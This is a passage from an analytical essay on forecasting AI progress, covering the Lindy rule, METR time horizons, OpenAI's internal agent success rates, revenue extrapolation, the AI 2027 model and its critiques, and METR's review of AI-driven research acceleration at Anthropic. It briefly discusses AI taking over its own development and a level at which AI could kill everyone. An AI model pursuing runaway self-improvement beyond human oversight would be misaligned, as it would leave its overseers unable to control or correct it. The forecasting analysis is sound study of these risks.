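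His second example is solar power. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* projected that the yearly amount of new solar capacity would level off, but in Alexander's account it kept growing at the same rate. The International Energy Agency, which publishes the *Outlook*, presents its main projections as scenarios based on government policies rather than forecasts. Readers who used them as forecasts are therefore partly to blame, though the scenarios were still a poor guide to what happened.

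Alexander's third example is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. He says these kept showing the decline slowing while the actual rates continued to fall. He adds that the decline may finally have stopped in South Korea, but not in Colombia or Chile.

Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so the examples can't show how often forecasts of a slowdown fail. The warnings that OpenAI's 2018 compute trend would soon become unaffordable also forecast a slowdown, and they were right.

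Alexander recommends the *Lindy rule* for a process that nobody understands. The rule holds that a process of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He illustrates it with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect the second to erupt much sooner.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the process's life. If it has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* in total, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least *s* more years if *a*/*T* is no larger than *a*/(*a* + *s*), and the probability of that is *a*/(*a* + *s*) itself. The chance that it ends within *s* years is therefore

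1 − *a*/(*a* + *s*).

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 1 − 10/70, or 86%.

Setting the chance to one half gives *s* = *a*, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, which is wrong because the distribution has such a long tail that its mean is infinite. If the trend could last at most 100 more years, the mean would be 19 years, and with a limit of 1,000 years it would be 35. A forecaster who needs an expected duration therefore has to choose a limit.

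### Choosing when the clock started

The rule needs only one number, the age of the trend, but people can reasonably disagree about it.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 2040 |
| 2018, GPT-1 | 8 years | 20% | 38% | 2034 |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 2033 |
| 2024, first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 2028 |

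(Alexander mentions GPT-1 as a possible start but dates it to 2017; OpenAI released it in June 2018.)

The first three starting dates give fairly similar chances that the trend will end in the next two years. The last one more than doubles the 22%, and Alexander's wording supports using it. He applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's horizons began to grow faster in 2024. The 22% is the chance that a trend dating from 2019 ends, but a forecaster who extends the recent pace is relying on a trend that is only two years old.

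The rule also doesn't indicate whether progress will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. The 22% covers both possibilities, so estimating the chance of a plateau requires some other basis for dividing it.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster applies the rule to time or to the level reached. Sandberg and colleagues point out that, for a quantity of unknown scale, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of twice the present level. A time horizon that doubles every 207 days would reach that ceiling in about seven months. Applied to time, the rule gives a median of seven more years of growth, during which the horizon would increase about 5,000-fold.

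Sandberg and colleagues consider the version for levels misleading on a sigmoid, because the curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top. They accept the version for time as a way to estimate a turning point if the starting date is known, but they advise caution and cite two critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. The assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment is doubtful for AI, because people usually start asking how long a trend will last once it has become famous or begun to look strained.

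### Air speed, money and missing drivers

Alexander's example of a real plateau is the air speed record. The record rose through several changes of technology, such as the move to jets when propeller planes approached their limit, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since an SR-71 Blackbird set it in 1976. Official records went back to 1906, so in 1976 the Lindy rule would have given even odds of another 70 years of new records and a 1.4% chance that they would end within a year. This single case doesn't refute the rule, which implies that about one in 70 trends of that age will end within a year.

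Alexander suggests that an engineer could have done better than the Lindy rule by working out the top speed of the existing engines, and an economist by seeing that no government wanted to pay for the next kind. He recommends the rule only when forecasters lack such knowledge.

Some of that knowledge exists for AI. Training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. After seven more years at that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of the yearly output of the American economy. So spending can't keep growing this fast for as long as the rule's median. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect that scaling can continue at its current pace for another few years. What happens to capabilities after that depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether AI speeds up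 its own development, which are both much harder to predict than spending.

Some defenders of trend lines think that listing the causes of progress makes forecasters too pessimistic, because they can see how each known cause might run out but can't list methods that nobody has invented yet. A list made in early 2024 would probably have included chips, money and training data, but it might well have left out reasoning models, which arrived that September. On this view, forecasters should give some weight to the plain trend even when they can't say what will sustain it.

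How much weight to give an extrapolated trend depends on how often trends have outlasted their known causes, and a few famous successes can't show how often that happens. A forecaster in 2009 who extended the previous decade's growth in Spain's economy would have been far too optimistic about the next decade.

New methods also might not arrive in time to replace the old ones. AI has had two long periods of reduced funding and interest, known as AI winters, from roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. Computers kept getting better at chess throughout both, so neither winter is easy to see on a chart of chess performance.

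## From test tasks to work inside AI companies

A forecaster can extend METR's line correctly and still be wrong about when AI will take over AI research. METR's tasks come with written instructions and a program scores the answers, but taking over research would mean doing the jobs that researchers hand over in the middle of a project, often without saying exactly what they want. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between tidy tasks and messy real work as one of the four main open questions about when AGI will arrive. Until September 2026, there was hardly any public data on the size of that difference.

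### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. Both cover coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs to carry out a job, and the jobs came from OpenAI's own researchers.

| Time a person would need (estimated) | Agents succeeded alone, March 2026 | October 2026 |
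|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends more on the kind of work than on these differences in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

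OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. People certainly delegate differently now. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. The table understates the improvement if researchers also hand over harder jobs of the same length as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

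### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data, and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, to estimate how short a job must be for agents to finish it 80% of the time. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with 80% horizons inferred from the ECI, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one, which puts them at about 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

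Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Google's chart covers only one period, so this claim depends on OpenAI's data alone. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might need as little as a tenth of that. OpenAI's first report describes its lengths only as the time a human would take. If that human is the specialist who assigned the job, 16 minutes could be as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap could shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

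The 8.8-hour figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by August was Claude Mythos Preview's, at a little over three hours, or 12 times Naam's OpenAI figure. Applying both corrections in full leaves almost no gap. That overcorrects, though, because OpenAI's October models are newer than Mythos Preview and would probably score higher on METR's test.

### The same data at 50% and at 80%

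Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart with a threshold of only 50% success doesn't measure reliability. He adds that METR's 80% chart has the same shape but much lower values. In OpenAI's data, the shape may differ as well.

Two success rates are enough to draw a logistic curve like METR's. The table does this with the success rates for OpenAI's two bands, placing the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

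| Fit | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month has its own steepness | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Each month has its own steepness | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Both months share one steepness | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Both months share one steepness | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

All four rows come from the same four success rates. The odds of success rose more on the longer jobs than on the shorter ones, so October's own curve is flatter than March's. Extending that flatter curve back to 80% leads to very short jobs. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards and this calculation does not.)

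The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If October's rate for the shorter band had been 44% instead of 46%, the separate fit would give an 80% horizon of 9 minutes, and at 48% it would give 26 minutes. The same changes would only move the 50% horizon between 1.8 and 2.6 hours.

There is some reason to give every AI system the same steepness. Nguyen and Fithian found that doing so predicts held-out results on METR's tasks better than fitting each system separately. It also makes the 50% horizon about five times the 80% horizon, within METR's usual range of four to six. However, METR gives every model the same tasks, while the jobs at OpenAI change from month to month, so the true steepness there may have changed too.

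Whether the gap is growing depends largely on this choice. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article. At that pace, and at five points per doubling, the horizon should double 1.9 times in seven months. The shared fit gives 2.0 doublings, so the gap stays about the same, while the separate fit gives 0.4 at 80%, so the gap nearly triples.

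OpenAI's charts divide jobs into several bands, so Naam had more than two to work with. If agents reach 80% on the shortest jobs, he could estimate the horizon with less extrapolation, and his slow growth rate would be better evidence than the slow row in the table.

Averaging over very different kinds of work can also make the 80% horizon misleading. Suppose agents always succeed at half of the jobs and always fail at the other half, whatever their length. The success rate is then 50% at every length, so there is no 80% horizon, but a researcher who knows which jobs the agents can do can still rely on them for those jobs at any length. OpenAI's range from 25% to 79% is a less extreme example of such variation.

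### Checking the adjustments

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable jobs and for errors in the tools that agents use. He says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The effect is easy to test on October's separate fit by assuming that some jobs could not have succeeded and calculating the success rate on the rest.

| Jobs that could not succeed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
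|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The shares in the table are invented. The 80% horizon nearly triples from the first row to the last, but 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of 8.8 hours, so Naam is right that this correction alone would not close the gap.

Mistakes in scoring have a similar effect. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether jobs had succeeded. Suppose such a classifier mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. A true success rate *p* then appears as 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A true 50% still appears as 50%, but agents need a true rate of 87.5% to appear to reach 80%. Random errors of this kind therefore shorten the measured 80% horizon but don't change the 50% horizon.

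Other features of the data could make the agents look better than they are. In September, OpenAI left out jobs with an uncertain outcome, and failures may be more common among those. Researchers are also unlikely to delegate jobs that they think are hopeless. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs in the September report involved at least one human intervention. Nobody helps the agent in METR's test, so the November rates, which count only unaided successes, are more comparable to METR's results. But those rates may leave out some jobs that the agent would have finished alone, because a researcher may step in just to save time.

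A controlled test closer to real research could avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) has tried one based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It measures the horizon in money instead of hours. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, agents had horizons between zero and $3,000 after more than $10,000 was spent. These runs don't yet form a trend, but they suggest that agents were far from replacing people at this kind of open-ended optimisation, even though a program can easily score the results.

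### Different levels, similar slopes

Even if Naam's 33-fold gap is real, an earlier post by Joel Becker of METR, *Straight lines on graphs*, gives a reason not to worry much about gaps of this kind. Becker assumes that AI is much better in some domains than in others but improves at a similar rate in all of them. He cites estimates of time horizons in several domains by his colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng. AI systems were far worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at other tasks, but the horizons grew at similar rates. Becker expects writing quality and the judgement to choose good research problems to follow the same pattern, with a doubling every three to seven months.

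On this view, a gap only delays a milestone. Closing a 33-fold gap takes log₂ 33, or about five doublings. That is 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and just under three years if each takes seven. Google's 41-fold gap adds about a month to the 20-month estimate. Naam accepts this arithmetic, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His claim about growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

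If the slopes differ, the delay depends on the milestone. The table assumes that the benchmark-based 80% horizon is 8.8 hours in October 2026 and doubles every four months, so it reaches a working month (167 hours) after 17 months. The horizon for real work is assumed to start at 16 minutes.

| Doubling time in real work | Reaches one working month after | Delay behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
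| 4 months | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 19 months | 14.7 years | 13.3 years |

In the first row, the delay is the same for every milestone. In the second, the delay grows by two months each time the milestone doubles, and the gap doubles every year.

Becker doesn't believe that the slopes are exactly equal, and his post gives a good reason for doubt. He suspects that the tasks in METR's test increasingly resemble the tasks companies train their models on, because both need to be easy to check automatically. Progress on those tasks is real, but they may be a narrowing part of all work. If so, a more representative set would show a shallower slope. He separates general progress, which comes from pretraining and improves everything, from later training aimed at particular problems. He supposes, very informally, that general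 progress might double time horizons every six months, while targeted training adds further speed in fields that companies choose.

But the companies have chosen software and AI research, so the work inside OpenAI should benefit from the faster kind of progress. METR also found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because AI was doing research, which makes it hard to believe that agents' usefulness there has barely grown. Anthropic hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents became reliable on longer jobs or whether less reliable agents were enough.

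### Uneven steps on METR's scale

Counting doublings also assumes that each one takes about the same effort. Nguyen and Fithian found one exception on METR's scale, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The two researchers estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take. Both versions of their model predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they used.

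This changes the 20-month delay only slightly, because less than one of the five doublings between 16 minutes and 8.8 hours lies on the flat stretch. But Naam's starting points do lie on it. If jobs at OpenAI behave like METR's tasks, a small gain in ability should quickly move the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 30, which would make the slow growth he reports more surprising. Either ability barely improved, or job length relates to difficulty differently inside the company.

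In other kinds of work, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply its method to video understanding, where human time correlated only weakly with AI success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak correlation across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon for such work is hard to interpret, even if it grows smoothly.

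Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system on METR's software tasks. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, the scores nearly matched METR's horizons. So the chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. But the longest tasks available take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with the logarithm of length beyond that. A horizon of one working month could be easier or much harder to reach than counting doublings suggests.

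### What happens at a given height

A forecaster can also correctly predict the level a trend line will reach without knowing what AI will be able to do at that level. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, grants that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. It gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity can follow a straight line for years, but nobody could have used it to work out how well a model would play chess at each point without building the model and trying it. Nobody knows the level at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, either.

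The objection applies most strongly to abstract scores such as perplexity or the ECI. METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid it, since an hour of a programmer's work means something to most readers. OpenAI's reports show that much is still open to interpretation. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs without help. These statements can both be true, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate and an intern is allowed to ask for help.

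Agents can be useful even if their success rate is low. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical answers from people whose employer sells the product, but the median researcher was also using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. An agent that fails half the time can save a lot of work if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. But TechRadar reports that jobs that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

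How capable AI must be to speed up research depends partly on how quickly people can check its work, which METR's test doesn't measure.

### Extending revenue instead

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, so in 2025 Ege Erdil proposed extrapolating AI revenue, which is closer to economic effects. The natural endpoint for this trend is the amount employers pay for remote work today.

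1. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.
3. He extends the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at a constant percentage rate. It reaches $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or about 2032 or 2033.

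METR's trend lines projected a 50% horizon of one month between late 2026 and mid-2029, so extrapolating revenue gives later dates, though for a more demanding event. Erdil also expects revenue growth to slow. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, and then its growth rate fell tenfold. He favours a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years on this curve, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. Erdil's median estimate for the time until all remote work is automated was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

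Which revenue series is extrapolated matters as much as which benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, up 4.8-fold in a year. At that pace it would reach $20 trillion in early 2030, but if it doubled each year it would take until 2035. Growth of 4.8-fold a year is unlikely to last, but extrapolating it shows that revenue doesn't always give a slower forecast than benchmarks do.

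The two approaches give closer results with Naam's figures. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon reaches a working month in late 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in mid-2031 if it doubles every six.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of automation. Nvidia's sales reflect what companies spend on building AI, so they can rise because investors expect automation that has not happened yet. Falling prices make revenue understate automation. If AI did all of today's remote work for a tenth of the current wage bill, revenue from that work would be $2 trillion, and a forecaster waiting for $20 trillion would not realize that the work had been automated.

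## AI 2027 and the models that followed it

A trend line doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development. In April 2025 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario about that effect. In the story, which Scott Alexander wrote, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. None of the authors thought 2027 was the median year for this, but they argued that it was plausible and published a model of the timing to show why. They have since revised the model several times in public, so outsiders can see why its dates changed.

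### How the 2025 model worked

The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder* for internal use, meaning a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. A later post by the team, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, summarises the model's two methods. One forecasts when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research tasks, then adds the time to get from there to real work at a company. The other extends METR's time horizons in four steps, and most of the later argument was about this method.

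1. Start from METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, and a co-author chose a month and a half.
3. Work out when the horizon will reach that length, and add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
4. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up research along the way.

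The team drew most of the inputs at random from ranges and repeated the calculation many times to get a spread of dates.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

For the third step, the team gave about 45% of the weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential. On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes *T* months, the next two take 0.9*T* and 0.81*T*. The first *n* doublings together take

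*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*T*(1 − 0.9^*n*).

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10*T*, ten times the length of the first doubling, but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. If each doubling is instead shorter than the last by a fraction α, the limit is *T*/α.

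The table shows how long the curve takes to reach the two thresholds, assuming 167 working hours in a month. It leaves out the fourth step, which would shorten all of these times.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon of 1.5 months (10 doublings) | Horizon of 10 years (16.3 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
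| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Choosing the higher one delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential, but by only eight months on the 10% curve. The starting point also matters little on the 10% curve. A system with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one, would still reach a month and a half within 45 months.

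On this curve, the date depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10%. The team had little evidence for the 10%, and the first version of the model used it in every simulation.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a critique of the model. He objected that the shape of the curve largely determined the result, and that neither theory nor data supported that shape. Many other curves fit METR's data equally well and lead to different forecasts. He also ran the model backwards and found that it matched neither the measured time horizons nor a plausible history of how much AI had sped up research.

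METR's chart uses release dates, so if the delay between training and release is shrinking, successive models appear closer together than they were when companies finished them, and progress looks faster than it is. The team had originally argued that companies releasing models sooner after training was a reason to expect faster growth, when it was a reason to expect slower growth than the chart shows. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

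The team still thinks time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, for two reasons. First, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must be faster than exponential at some point. Second, they argue that a few general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, matter more as tasks get longer, so a system that can do a thousand-year task probably has most of the skills it needs for a two-thousand-year one.

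The first argument doesn't establish when the curve bends upwards. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches a month, or ten years. titotal raised a plausible counterargument to the second, which is that there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short tasks, so long projects may be disproportionately hard for a system that learns from examples.

The team accepted several criticisms and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. A bug in the code for AI's effect on research speed had made the median about nine months too early. Fixing that and the other problems, along with some small improvements, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team attributed most of the model's poor fit to past data to the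 same bug. After the fix, the faster-than-exponential curve fitted past horizons much better, though the exponential fitted worse. The team called the better fit lucky, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

### Modelling or intuition

A larger disagreement was over what such a model is good for. In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data. He declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would also be shaky, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

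The team answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. That person might put the chance of human-level AI arriving during the course at 10% and go anyway. Someone who refuses to consider the question is also making a forecast, because ignoring AI in effect assumes that it is far off. Advice to prepare for extreme uncertainty doesn't settle the question either, since it could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or taking seriously the predictions of AI companies' own staff that it will arrive soon.

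Lifland is right that people can't avoid acting on some forecast, but they can use a simple baseline instead of intuition or an elaborate model. An exponential with the team's own starting values and no feedback reaches a horizon of a month and a half in January 2029 and ten years in May 2031. The corrected model's median of November 2029 falls between those dates, so this two-parameter baseline would have given about the same answer with much less code and fewer opportunities for error.

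Intuition also did reasonably well here. Lifland's personal median was 2030 when the team's model gave December 2028. He explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, that he had allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. Later corrections moved the model in the direction he had guessed. This supports combining a model with judgement, although the improvement in this case came from the judgement.

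METR's later measurements don't yet settle the shape of the curve. In May 2026, 13 months after AI 2027 came out, METR's highest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Starting from 15 minutes, the 10% curve gives 2.4 hours for that date, an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time gives 1.9 hours, and METR's original 207-day line gives 0.9 hours, so all three are too low. The gap between the first two projections is small compared with METR's measurement error, and METR had changed its test in the meantime.

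### Grading the scenario

People can start scoring a detailed scenario long before the final event, which is an advantage over predicting only a date. Early in 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. A score of 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long.

Progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including useful but unreliable coding agents. One exception was the leading company's lead, which the scenario put at three to nine months. The team judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most.

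The team got the 65% figure by first averaging within categories such as compute and benchmarks, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In the scenario, AI takes off between the start and end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

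Besides applying the 65%, the team expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90%.

### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The team's next model, released in December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing promising directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. The team calls this point the *superhuman AI researcher*. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

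The first stage still starts from METR's chart and a guess about the time horizon that full coding automation requires. It then adjusts for possible limits on chips, money and staff, for faster-than-exponential growth, and for the help AI gives to research. Some of the inputs come from data, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that the rest are intuitive guesses.

With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted 2032. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, and less came from new evidence about AI itself. The forecast is sensitive to this estimate. For example, if a superhuman coder is six years away with no speed-up, it is four years away if AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast on average, and three if AI doubles the pace.

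Both lead forecasters then adjusted the result. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that full coding automation was no more than five years away, but decided it was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

In August 2026 the team added two other ways to forecast when coding would be automated, one based on revenue and the other on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full coding automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave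 nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. If the starting uplift is instead 1.04, which he regarded as roughly the lowest credible value, the uplift method gives 44 months.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outside forecasters can't directly observe how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, and public benchmarks don't directly measure it. METR got closer to measuring it than anyone had before. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

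The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement that progress had about doubled applies to well-specified tasks.

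METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one obvious explanation.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not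 all agree, even with access to the evidence.

METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A forecaster who relied on that report would have started from figures that were too low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

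### How firm is 1.9?

The estimate depends on the choice of models and method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

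Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, then returned to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the internal models make that view much harder to defend.

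An informal reanalysis in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that METR's chart also fits a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope matters for forecasting because a single jump permanently raises the level but not the growth rate.

METR listed reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has at times understated the change in practical usefulness.

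### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. (She took no part in METR's investigation.)

1. If training compute contributes *c* to the growth rate of effective compute and better algorithms contribute *m*, doubling the total while *c* stays fixed requires algorithms to contribute 2*m* + *c*. That is 2.5 times as much as before if *m* is twice *c*, and three times as much if they are equal. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.
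2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that output depends on them equally, as the square root of their product. With the same experiment compute, labour must then rise by the square of two to three, or fourfold to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is about tenfold.

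In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this agreement surprisingly close. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't simply add up across a company.

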